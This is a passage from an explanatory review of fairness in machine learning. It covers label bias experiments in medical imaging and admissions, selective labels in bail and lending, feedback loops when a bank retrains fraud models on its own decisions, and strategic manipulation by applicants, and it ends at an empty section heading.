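Researchers can measure the damage from wrong labels directly by changing some labels they believe to be correct. Ceccon and colleagues did this for eight combinations of dataset and group. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and left the test labels alone. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, as in the last section, and the strength of the proxies, measured as an AUC.

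| Dataset and group with flipped labels | Proxy strength | 0% flipped | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays: women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Adult: unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime: communities not classed as white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Adult: women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k: dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
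| German credit: applicants aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS: Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables: people who are not white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The four groups that were easiest to identify had the four largest increases. In the X-rays, the network found about 46% of the disease in men when the labels were correct, and this rate stayed fairly stable, so a gap of 0.48 means it had almost stopped finding disease in women. For COMPAS and Folktables, where the proxies are weakest, the gap did not change significantly even when every positive label was flipped.

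False labels can harm both groups without widening the gap between them. In COMPAS, Folktables and the German data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too, because the models' errors were not confined to the group with the false labels. Ceccon and colleagues write that unfairness grows with flipping in all their experiments, but the COMPAS gap was slightly smaller with every label flipped than with none.

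The eight comparisons differ in many ways besides proxy strength, so the pattern in the table is only suggestive. For a more direct test, Ceccon and colleagues deleted features one at a time from the Adult data on women and the Folktables data, starting with those most closely related to the group. As they deleted more features, flipped labels had less effect on the gap, especially in Adult, where the proxies were initially stronger. Deleting features also removes information about income or employment, which could account for some of the change.

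Jones and Glocker describe a similar experiment, first published in 2023, on medical images. They trained classifiers to predict age, sex, race or skin type for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on correct labels.

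Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination with a separability below 0.9. Above that, accuracy on the mislabelled group fell more as separability rose. Accuracy on the other group mostly did not fall, except in one of the collections of chest X-rays divided by sex, where it fell for men too. Jones and Glocker suggest that the model had learned separate tasks for men and women and so had fewer useful examples for each.

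That doesn't make 0.9 a safe limit. Both teams measured a separability of about 0.89 on the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k. Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy with 25% of positives mislabelled, but Ceccon and colleagues found a significantly wider gap in true positive rates with 20% mislabelled. Missed disease lowers the true positive rate directly, whereas accuracy also counts the healthy people the model still classifies correctly. The retina results also varied a lot between runs, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

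### Leaving the mislabelled group out

A developer might do better to leave a group out of the training data than to include it with wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues argue that this can be true even when only 20% of the positive labels are wrong. In six of their eight comparisons, the gap was smaller with the group left out than with it included.

The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. Only the difference for unmarried people in Adult, −0.13, was more than one standard deviation below zero, and it was already −0.07 when all the labels were correct, for the reason given in the last section. The differences for Crime (−0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17) and German credit (−0.09, also with 0.17) could easily have had the opposite sign in another run. An average over ten runs varies less than a single run, so some of these differences may be real, but a developer who trains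 one model can't rely on seeing them.

The two exceptions, COMPAS and the X-rays, are also doubtful. Once a group is removed from the training data, its labels can't affect the model, so it should also be possible to calculate the differences from the paper's separate results for removal and flipping. Those results give −0.05 for COMPAS and −0.03 for the X-rays, compared with the published +0.02 and +0.03. Negative differences would support Ceccon and colleagues' claim, though both are still only about as large as their standard deviations.

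Even a reliable reduction in the gap would not show how well the model serves either group. The results do support a more modest warning, which Ceccon and colleagues also give, that hastily adding records of a disadvantaged group may not help its members if nobody has checked the labels.

### Outlines of tumors and faces

The flipping experiments tested models on correct labels, which hospitals often lack. This is a particular problem in segmentation, where a model outlines an object such as a tumor. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so many datasets use outlines produced by software.

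Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied 1,506 breast MRI scans with two sets of outlines, one drawn by sixteen radiologists and the other by an existing program. The program's outlines were less accurate for women aged 40 or under than for women aged 55 or over. The researchers trained a model on the radiologists' outlines, using equal numbers from each age group, and evaluated it with the Dice score, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. The gap between the model's best and worst age groups was 0.040 when it was scored against the radiologists' outlines and 0.056, or 40% more, when it was scored against the program's. The researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect.

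Training on the program's outlines instead widened the true gap to 0.066. The score fell for everyone, but the drop for the youngest women (0.051) was about twice the drop for the oldest (0.025).

A gap remained with the radiologists' outlines, so wrong labels were not the only cause. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap. Tumors in the younger women were 66% larger on average and more varied, which may make them harder to learn. Another experiment, meant to show that the model was not sensitive to label quality, is less convincing. The researchers swapped in the program's outlines only where they already closely matched the radiologists', so the labels changed little. When they did this for the older women, the gap still rose to 0.057, which is more than the increase they had attributed to the biased ruler.

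Testing a model against biased labels can also make it look better as it gets worse. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) took 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the labelled outlines of some of the women. They measured overlap as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the model seemed to do 11.4 percentage points worse on women, though the true gap was 5.5 points. With three-quarters shrunk, the apparent gap fell to 10.0 points while the true gap rose to 17.0. By then the model had probably learned to draw small outlines for women, so it agreed with the false labels more often.

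Wrong labels also made the groups easier to separate. The distance between the network's average representations of men and women rose from 7.5 with correct outlines to 19.0 when every woman's outline was shrunk. This makes sense because sex helps predict the label once the labels depend on it. Label bias therefore partly determines how easily a model can tell groups apart, and its effects also depend on the model being able to do so.

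Parikh and colleagues also propose a check for datasets that have no correct labels. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and count the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the recorded outline. When they shrank half of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% for women and stayed near 3% for men. The signal weakened when every outline was wrong, because the model then had only wrong outlines to learn from. In photographs of skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before they altered any outlines, and the check doesn't show whether the darker-skin images have worse labels or are harder to outline.

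Their remedy deliberately uses group membership. During training, the network learns a separate outlining style for each group. In use, it outlines everyone in the style of the group with the better labels. This reduced the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half of the women's outlines were shrunk, and from 21.0 to about 9 when all of them were. Methods that discourage the network from encoding the group did not reduce the gap at all in the first case, perhaps because they hide the group less thoroughly than deleting a column does. The remedy depends on knowing which group has good labels. If none does, the network will outline everyone in a bad style.

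### Rubrics in place of text embeddings

Hiding which group a person belongs to is also difficult in written material. Many systems for screening job or university applications first turn each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had given each application a score from 4 to 20, which the researchers treated as the truth. The researchers then created biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of k points and lowering women's by the same amount.

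A simple model could tell men from women by their embeddings with an AUC of 0.996, even though the researchers had left out the demographic fields. When they replaced names, pronouns and similar clues with neutral wording, the AUC was still 0.813.

To measure bias, they rewrote each application so that it appeared to come from a man or from a woman, and compared the predictions for the two versions. They prove that, for a model that fits the biased labels perfectly, the bias in the labels adds

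2k × [P(man | male version) − P(man | female version)]

to the average difference between the predictions. The probabilities are the model's chances of identifying the writer as a man from what the embedding contains. The term in brackets was 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the bias in the labels would reach the predictions. With k at 2.5, a program that admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score would have taken almost no women.

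As an alternative, Isley and colleagues list what ought to count before training a model. They wrote a rubric of 396 measures with the admissions staff, including coursework, grades and work experience, and had language models score every application on each one. The rubric scores predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.617. Models trained on them treated the male and female versions almost identically. At every level of bias, these models also selected the class with the best balance of men and women and the highest true scores. The embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric scores did, but predicted the true scores worse, the same reversal Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found with medical costs.

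The test favored rubrics because it treated the officers' scores as the truth, and the program's own admissions staff had helped decide what went into the rubric. When judged by undergraduate grades and standardized test scores, the rubric models did well but did not always come first. Writing a rubric also takes a lot of expert time, and leaving out group membership could do harm in medicine, where it sometimes helps predict risk.

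A rubric offers less protection against bias that works through something it records. In another test, Isley and colleagues added a bonus to the scores of applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still gave the same predictions to male and female versions of an application, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew, because the rubric recorded each applicant's major.

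## Blocked applications and refused bail: labels that are never observed

The hospitals and admissions officers in the last section had a label for every case, even if some of the labels were wrong. When a judge refuses bail, the case gets no label, because the court can't find out whether the defendant would have missed a hearing or committed another crime if released. The court observes these outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample because a judge picked them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail to describe this difficulty.

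The blocked bank applicants from the first section are in much the same position as jailed defendants, and the same mathematics applies to both. The difference is that each applicant was already honest or dishonest when the bank decided, while whether a jailed defendant would have committed another crime if released is hypothetical.

The outcome Y is observed only after a decision D = 1, such as release or approval. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model trained on the available labels therefore estimates P(Y=1 | X, D=1), but the judge needs P(Y=1 | X). Suppose 100 young defendants with no criminal record look identical in the files. Of the 50 with a stable home, 10% would reoffend if released, compared with 40% of the 50 without one. A judge who learns at the hearing which defendants have a stable home releases only those 50.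 The recorded reoffending rate for young defendants with no record is then 10%, although it would be 25% if all 100 were released. A model trained on these records would recommend releasing all of them.

The problem now arises well beyond courts and banks. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats it as the core obstacle to testing AI in work that people currently do, because the test data come from the decisions that the AI is supposed to improve.

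### Missing labels and made-up ones

Labels can be missing without any being wrong. A careful bank would leave Y* blank for everyone it blocked, and every label it did record could be correct. Label noise appears only when someone fills in the blanks, as the bank in the first section did when it recorded Y* as fraud for everyone it had blocked.

Hospitals often fill in the opposite value. Doctors decide whom to test for a disease, and untested patients are labeled healthy in the training data. If 10% of each group is sick, and doctors test 80% of the sick people in group a but only 50% in group b, the recorded prevalence is 8% in group a and 5% in group b.

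Leaving the missing labels blank also has a drawback, because many questions then have no single answer. Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants from group a, and 35 of them default. Here Y = 1 means that a person would default if given a loan. The default rate among borrowers is 5%. For all 1,000 applicants, it could be anywhere from 3.5% (35/1,000), if everyone refused would have repaid, to 33.5% (335/1,000), if none of them would have. The width of this range always equals the share refused, here 30 percentage points, so collecting a million more applications under the same policy would not narrow it.

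Suppose the lender accepts only 400 of 1,000 applicants from group b, and 20 of them default.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 30% | 60% |
| Default rate among borrowers | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate among all applicants | 3.5% to 33.5% | 2% to 62% |
| Share of would-be repayers refused (FPR) | 0% to 31% | 0% to 61% |

The two groups look equally reliable among borrowers, but in the full population, group b's default rate could be 31.5 points lower than group a's or 58.5 points higher. Predictive equality is just as uncertain, and the uncertainty is greatest for the group that the lender refuses most. Only demographic parity avoids this uncertainty, because it compares the shares refused and needs no labels.

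Measuring fairness only among borrowers can be misleading. Equal opportunity here means giving loans to the same share of each group's applicants who would repay. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that the measured gap is always zero, because everyone in the data who repaid a loan had received one. The rate is therefore 100% in both groups, however many good applicants the lender turned away.

Assumptions can narrow the ranges. If refused applicants would default at least as often as the borrowers, and at most three times as often, group a's rate lies between 5% and 8% and group b's between 5% and 11%. The lender has to argue that three times is a sensible limit, since its records contain nothing to test it.

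### A bank that retrains on its own decisions

In the companion paper, Pombal and colleagues tested what happens when a bank fills in the missing labels for blocked applications and continues training models on the data. They divided the eight months of real account applications into four overlapping rounds. In each round, they trained LightGBM models with 50 different settings, chose the one that performed best on a validation month, and ran it on the following month.

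| Round | Training months | Validation month | Test month | Months with filled-in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | None |
| 2 | 1–4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 5 and 6 |
| 4 | 1–6 | 7 | 8 | 5, 6 and 7 |

After each round, the test month became the next validation month, and later part of the training data. It was labelled as a bank would have recorded it. Every applicant the model had flagged counted as a fraud, and so did every fraud it had missed, since missed frauds eventually come to light. Each time, the researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged 5% of the people recorded as honest in the validation month. They calculated the real false positive rate (FPR) from the true labels, which a bank could not see.

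The real FPR for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. For younger applicants it probably rose from about 5% to 15%. The paper prints 15% for both rounds, but this must be a misprint, because Pombal and colleagues describe a three-fold rise, and a rise from 15% to 45% would not fit on their chart, whose scale ends at 30%. The bank would have believed throughout that it was refusing 5% of honest applicants.

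Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. Suppose that each new model ranks applicants exactly as the last one did. In month 5, the first model flags the most suspicious-looking 5% of honest people, and the bank records them as frauds. The second model has to flag 5% of those still recorded as honest, who are the other 95%. To reach them it first passes through everyone flagged before, so its real FPR is 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.75%. In round k the rate is

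real FPR = 1 − 0.95^k,

which gives 14.3% in the third round and 18.5% in the fourth. If older people make up about a fifth of applicants, final rates of 30% and 15% average out to 18%. The agreement is close enough to suggest that the moving threshold, more than any change in what the models learned, drove the overall rise.

The growing gap between age groups needs a further cause, and the labels supply one. All true frauds end up with the right label, whether the bank catches or misses them, so the errors run in one direction only:

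recorded fraud rate = p + (1 − p) × FPR,

with p for the true rate in the group. With true rates of 2% and 1%, and the FPRs of the first round, month 5 shows about 10% fraud among older applicants and 6% among younger ones. A true gap of 1 point has become a recorded gap of almost 4, and the next models learn from it that older people are riskier. Random label flips would leave the order of applicants within a group unchanged, but these errors land on the people whom the model already found suspicious.

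Pombal and colleagues then tried a common remedy, setting a separate threshold for each age group to equalize the FPRs on the validation labels. The gap on the true labels still tended to widen over time, although their poster notes that the validation data indicated otherwise. They don't explain why. If successive models ranked everyone identically, separate thresholds would make both groups' true FPRs rise together. If a new model's ranking were unrelated to the old one, previously flagged applicants would be scattered through it and the true FPR would stay near 5%. The gap may therefore have widened because successive models ranked older applicants more consistently than younger ones.

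They also tried discarding the oldest months of training data, as companies often do to save storage. Those months were the ones with accurate labels. Discarding them seemed to bring the real FPR closer to the rate the bank believed it had, but it widened the gap between the groups.

All of this comes from the records of one bank, which never checks the applications it flags. A bank whose staff investigated even some of its blocked applications would add fewer false labels.

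### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of a similar 100. The court knows the outcomes for the lenient judge's 90. The 20 of them with the highest predicted risk are treated as if the model had jailed them, which leaves 70, the same number as the strict judge released. If 12 of these 70 reoffend, compared with 15 of the strict judge's, the model's choices were better. The method doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done, and it works even if judges rely on facts missing from the files. It can't test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled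 Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to bail records in 2017 and found that an algorithm could outperform some judges.

That 2023 paper uses the same variation to narrow the bounds. If two loan officers see similar applicants, the true default rate is the same for both, so it must lie inside both ranges. If one officer accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 default, the range is 3.5% to 33.5%. If the other accepts 900 of 1,000 and 60 default, the range is 6% to 16%, which lies inside the first and is a third as wide.

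Estimating a single number requires a stronger assumption. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, heard by 268 judges. For each judge, they calculated the share of released defendants of each race who missed court or were arrested again. They then plotted these shares against the judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would have no missing labels, so the value at 100% estimates the true rate of misconduct. The estimates were 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. They depend on the trend continuing beyond the release rates of the most lenient judges.

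They used the same technique to check an algorithm they had trained on released defendants without giving it their race. When set to release 73% of defendants, as the city did, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of the gap was among defendants who would misbehave if released. The published estimates imply that the algorithm would release about 65% of them if white and 49% if Black. Among defendants who would not misbehave, the researchers could not distinguish the gap from zero. They call the 7.9-point gap discrimination, in a sense that includes accurate predictions based on real group differences. Chouldechova's identity implies that some such gap is hard to avoid when prevalence differs by 9 points.

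If Arnold and colleagues had ignored the missing labels and measured only released defendants, their estimate would have been just 1.2 points lower. This small gap is reassuring about New York, where judges detained about a quarter of defendants, but we can't assume it would be as small for a lender that refuses most of its applicants.

In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) trace this kind of discrimination to inputs that differ between people with the same potential outcome, which is class-conditional disparity. They use the random assignment of judges to measure these differences and then remove them. The resulting algorithms no longer discriminate by the paper's definition, and they predict misconduct more accurately because they correct for outcomes that were never observed.

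### Weighting and filling in

Without several decision-makers to compare, a lender can reweight the labels it has. Inverse propensity weighting counts each accepted person as 1 divided by their chance of acceptance. If the lender approves one in five applicants with a short credit history, each approved applicant counts as five people, to represent the four refused as well. At a chance of one in a hundred, a single borrower counts as a hundred, and one default can change the whole estimate substantially. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes how this instability may lead models to treat the same person differently from one update to the next.

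Weighting assumes that everyone had some chance of acceptance, which is called overlap, and that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A fraud model that blocks every application above a fixed score violates overlap, because nobody above that score ever gets a label and the weight would be 1 divided by zero. The bail example violates the second assumption because the files were incomplete. The judge released half of the young first offenders, so each one released counts double, but the estimated risk is still 10% instead of 25%. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that earlier methods for training and evaluating on such data generally make the second assumption, and develops bounds for use when it fails.

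Filling in missing labels can also be defensible if it is limited to the kinds of case on which experts nearly always agree, as the 2018 paper on expert consistency proposes. If almost every loan officer would refuse an applicant, the lender records a default. This assumes that the officers agree because they have good reason to expect a default. They might instead share a prejudice, which the labels would then reproduce. Agreement among many people is at least better evidence than a flag from a single model, especially when the bank will use the labels to train that model's replacement.

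Rateike and colleagues instead learn from refused applicants without labelling them, which is possible because refused applicants also filled in a form. They train a variational autoencoder on all applicants. This neural network compresses each record into a short description and then reconstructs the record from it, and the researchers use the descriptions to make decisions. The network can learn much of the population's structure without labels, so it relies less on extreme weights. In their tests on real data, the decisions were fairer, more profitable and more stable over time than those of the earlier weighting method. But the approach assumes that the true quality being judged is equally distributed across groups, which is the "we're all equal" worldview from the recidivism debate.

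### Approving some applicants to find out

The most direct remedy is to accept a few applicants whom the lender would otherwise refuse. Suppose the lender approves 50 of the 300 refused applicants in group a, chosen at random, and 10 of them default. The default rate among the refused is then about 20%, give or take 11 points, and the rate for all 1,000 applicants is about 9.5%, or roughly 6% to 13%. The lender takes on ten bad loans, and the range narrows from 30 points to less than 7 without any assumption about how the lender made its earlier decisions.

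Kilbertus and colleagues, whose method Rateike and colleagues build on, showed that some randomness of this kind is necessary. A fixed cut-off is the best policy when labels are representative, but when they are selective, a lender that always refuses the same people may never discover that it is wrong about them. The risk of making random decisions depends on the consequences of a mistake. A lender can budget for bad loans, but a court that released defendants at random would be risking other people's safety.

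Valdrighi and colleagues (2026) build exploration into a method for keeping decisions fair over many rounds, as earlier decisions change the applicants. A predictor fills in the missing labels. The true gap between groups is guaranteed to be at most 5 points if the observed gap and the error from filling in labels are each below 2.5 points. Nobody can observe that error, so they estimate an upper limit for it from people accepted in earlier rounds, weighted to resemble those refused. The method can lower this limit by refusing fewer people from a group for which the predictor's estimates are uncertain.

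They tested it in simulations of lending and school admissions. In the lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default. Four existing methods, three of them designed with fairness or other constraints in mind, left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in equal opportunity. The fairness methods did little better than the one that only maximized profit because they measured the gap among borrowers, where it is always zero. The new method had a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.05 for a version of an existing method that was given every true label. However, the new method earned less. From a starting balance of 1,000, its funds averaged 1,246, while the four others averaged more than 1,620. In the school admissions simulation, no method got the gap below 0.12, and the target was 0.05.

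The guarantee requires overlap, as weighting does. In the lending simulation, a variant that refused everyone with less than a 25% chance of approval still had a gap of only 0.05, so mild violations of overlap may not matter much.

### When the missing labels cannot change the answer

Sometimes a regulator doesn't need the missing labels. US employment law can forbid a selection procedure if another would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) examine when the available records are enough to prove that a better rule exists. They count a rule as better if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as close to demographic parity, and improves on at least one of these measures.

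Their test fills in each missing label with the existing rule's own decision, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. The bank in the retraining experiment filled in labels the same way for the people it blocked, but it treated those labels as true. Suppose a rule flags 1,000 people with the same features, and the outcomes of 600 are known, 550 of them honest. Even if the other 400 are all frauds, flagging everyone makes 550 mistakes and clearing everyone makes 450. Clearing everyone is therefore more accurate, however many of the 400 are frauds.

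Liu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If an existing yes-or-no rule fails the test, a single alternative rule that doesn't use group membership is more accurate for both groups and no further from demographic parity, whatever the missing labels are. A rule that passes may still be poor, because the test counts all its decisions with unknown outcomes as correct.

With overlap and no unrecorded influences, they can instead directly estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness, using any measure of either. The assumption-free test works only when outcomes are yes-or-no, accuracy is the share of correct decisions, and fairness is demographic parity. It also requires some known outcomes of both kinds for every combination of features, so it can't cover applicants whom a bank always blocks.

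## Fraudsters who adapt: patterns that change after training

The bank in the last section trained its models on false labels. A model trained on correct labels can also fail if fraudsters change their behaviour to evade it once it is running. It may then stop working for one group while working as before for the other.

This is class-conditional disparity combined with train-test disparity. Suppose a feature separates fraud from honest applications in group a but not in group b. After the bank starts using its model, the fraudsters in group a change until the feature no longer gives them away:

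P(X | Y=1, G=a) in training ≠ P(X | Y=1, G=a) in use.

The feature is now equally useless in both groups, so the new applications are less biased than the training data were. But the bank is still using the model it fitted to the old pattern.

### Drift, evasion and honest effort

Data also change even when nobody is trying to evade a model. In the bank records behind the Bank Account Fraud suite, the monthly fraud rate varied between 0.85% and 1.5%, according to Jesus and colleagues. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports that a random forest's AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on transactions from a later period. Data also differ between places, and *Retiring Adult* (2021) reports that models trained on census data from one US state changed unpredictably in both accuracy and fairness when applied to another.

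Evasion differs from this ordinary drift because the model causes the change. A bank can retrain on newer data to catch up with drift, but fraudsters can then adapt to the new model. Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the data in this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Mishler and Dalmasso that a model trained to be fair can become unfair once its use shifts the data.

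Honest people change their features too. A student who takes a test-preparation course may learn only how to take the test, which changes the features X but not the label Y, or may learn the subject, which changes both. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes that most research covers the first kind of change. The second kind can alter prevalence, and the fairness measures in the recidivism debate conflict only when prevalence differs between groups. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites work by Somerstep and colleagues showing that the effects of decisions can remove such conflicts.

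### Features that stop working

Pombal and colleagues simulated evasion on the same account-opening records as before. They assigned applicants to synthetic groups of equal size and with equal fraud rates, then added two columns that made fraud easier to detect in group a during the six training months but no longer helped in the two test months. They compared 50 LightGBM models across this setting, called Adaptation, and two others. In Performance Ideal, the columns stayed useful in the test months, as a bank would expect when choosing its model. Unbiased Baseline omitted the columns.

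When fraudsters adapted, the models that had looked best caught a smaller share of fraud and became less fair. They did worse than the baseline, even though they still had all the original features. Pombal and colleagues call these models "lazy" because they relied on the added columns and missed useful patterns in the original ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Groups a and b each have 100 fraudulent applications and 9,900 honest ones. In both groups, a fake-looking e-mail address appears in half of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the honest ones. A second clue appears in 90% of group a's fraudulent applications and 1% of its honest ones, but never in group b. The model receives each applicant's group as an input, and the bank flags anyone whose estimated chance of fraud is above 5%.

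| | Frauds caught, group a | Frauds caught, group b | FPR, group a | FPR, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second clue keeps working | 90 | 50 | 1% | 5% |
| Frauds lose the second clue | 1 | 50 | 1% | 5% |
| Second clue never existed | 50 | 50 | 5% | 5% |

In the training data, people in group a with a fake-looking address but no second clue have only a 1% chance of being fraudsters, because nearly all fraudsters have the second clue. The model therefore doesn't flag them. When the second clue disappears, half of group a's fraudsters still have fake-looking addresses, but the model misses almost all of them.

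The experiment used a different threshold, which always flagged 5% of honest applicants. With that threshold and perfect knowledge of the training probabilities, the model in the example would flag applicants in group a with fake-looking addresses until it reached the 5% limit, and would still catch 41 of the 100 frauds there after the change. But a real model would have to learn that pattern from the five training frauds in group a that have a fake-looking address and no second clue, instead of from 50. Once the second clue has accounted for most of the fraud in group a, LightGBM's later trees also have few errors left to correct there.

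The drop in fairness is harder to explain, because Pombal and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' false positive rates, which depend only on honest applicants. If only the fraudsters had changed, the same models would have kept the same ratio, as in the table. The simulation therefore probably also changed the added columns for honest applicants in group a. Evasion by fraudsters alone would create a gap between the groups in missed fraud, as in the first section's example.

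A bank chooses its model before the fraudsters adapt, when the models that rely most on the added columns catch the most fraud. It therefore picks one of those, which is why the best model in training was not the best in use. Testing on the most recent month doesn't help if the fraudsters haven't changed yet. Pombal and colleagues recommend methods that are robust to shifts in the data but did not test any. They published the results as a chart without numbers, and note that a different shift could do more or less damage.

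Other researchers can study the same pattern in Variant V of the Bank Account Fraud suite. Its two age groups are equal in size, each with 1.1% fraud. Two added columns make fraud easier to spot among younger applicants for the first six months, but not in the last two. Jesus and colleagues found that models caught much less fraud on Variant V than on Variant III, where the columns stay useful, and were no fairer. This comparison is cleaner than most in the suite because the two variants differ by design only in those last two months. However, Variant V equalizes only group size and fraud rate. Any other differences between the age groups in the base data remain, so the variant doesn't isolate evasion as well as the experiment with a synthetic group.

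### When adapting costs one group more

The theory of strategic classification describes how people change their features in response to a published rule. Each person weighs the benefit of a favourable decision against the effort or expense of changing. Most of this work treats the positive label as the desirable one, such as being qualified for a place or a loan. A false positive is then an unqualified person who is accepted, and a false negative is a qualified person who is rejected.

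Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, asked what happens when one group can adapt more easily than another. Suppose a college admits students by a test score, and anyone who would score at least 60 without coaching is ready for college. Coaching raises scores without adding knowledge. Applicants in group a will pay for up to 20 extra points, while those in group b will pay for only up to 10 because coaching costs them twice as much.

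A cut-off of 80 would admit exactly the ready applicants from group a, and a cut-off of 70 would do the same for group b. If the college has to use one cut-off and chooses 75, it admits unready applicants from group a whose real level is 55 to 59, and refuses ready applicants from group b whose real level is 60 to 64. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Whatever weight the college gives to each type of error, its best single rule never wrongly refuses anyone in group a or wrongly admits anyone in group b. If the groups are equally large and real levels are evenly spread, every cut-off from 70 to 80 produces the same number of errors, so the college can't use accuracy to decide which group to favour.

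Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing group b can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the college mainly wants to avoid rejecting ready applicants, so it sets the cut-off at 70. A subsidy then lets group b afford 18 points of coaching instead of 10, and the college raises the cut-off to 78. It admits the same people from group b as before, but someone who would score 70 without coaching used to pay nothing and now has to buy eight points. In group a, some applicants lose their places and others pay more to keep them. The college gains because it admits fewer unready applicants.

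### The cost to qualified people

Raising a cut-off to guard against gaming also affects people who deserved to pass. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people would have to pay to be accepted:

burden = E[lowest cost of being accepted | Y=1].

The social gap is group b's burden minus group a's. They prove that an institution can't become more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming without increasing the burden. If qualified people in both groups have the same features, but every change costs group b κ times as much, then

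gap = (κ − 1) × group a's burden.

If costs are 50% higher in group b, the gap is half of group a's burden, and it widens whenever the institution raises its cut-off. Raising the cut-off also widens the gap when costs are equal but qualified people in group b start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this starting disadvantage in 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their debts tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. The researchers assumed the costs of raising a score, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size. They suggest that institutions accept some gaming and set a cut-off between the one they would use if nobody gamed the scores and the one that would fully protect them against gaming.

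Constraints that equalize acceptance rates or error rates don't guarantee a smaller gap between groups in the cost of adapting. Keswani and Celis (2022) show this in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* and propose constraining that cost directly.

### Fair models that become less fair

Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, found that a classifier trained to be fair can become less fair than an ordinary one, even when everyone can adapt equally. Neither classifier uses group membership when it makes decisions. For classifiers based on a single score, and under mild conditions on the data, this reversal occurs over some range of adaptation if and only if the fair classifier has the higher cut-off.

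Suppose that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is largest at a cut-off of 50 and shrinks equally on either side. The ordinary rule has a cut-off of 60, and the fair rule has one of 70, where the gap is smaller. If everyone can add 20 points to their score, the two rules accept the same people as cut-offs of 40 and 50 would without gaming, so the fair rule now has the largest possible gap. If people can add only 5 points, the equivalent cut-offs are 55 and 65, and the fair rule is still fairer. The two gaps are equal at 15 points, and above that the ordinary rule is fairer.

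A fair rule tends to be stricter when many members of the advantaged group are just above the ordinary cut-off, because refusing them narrows the gap between the groups. They are then just below the new cut-off, so a small change is enough to get them accepted again.

Estornell and colleagues simulated adaptation with two fairness algorithms on three datasets. With several features, reversals were common in the data on law students and on crime in communities, but infrequent in the COMPAS data. The simulations are more a test of the mathematics than a forecast, because some of the features are hard or impossible for people to change, such as a defendant's count of juvenile offences.

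### Defences tested by group

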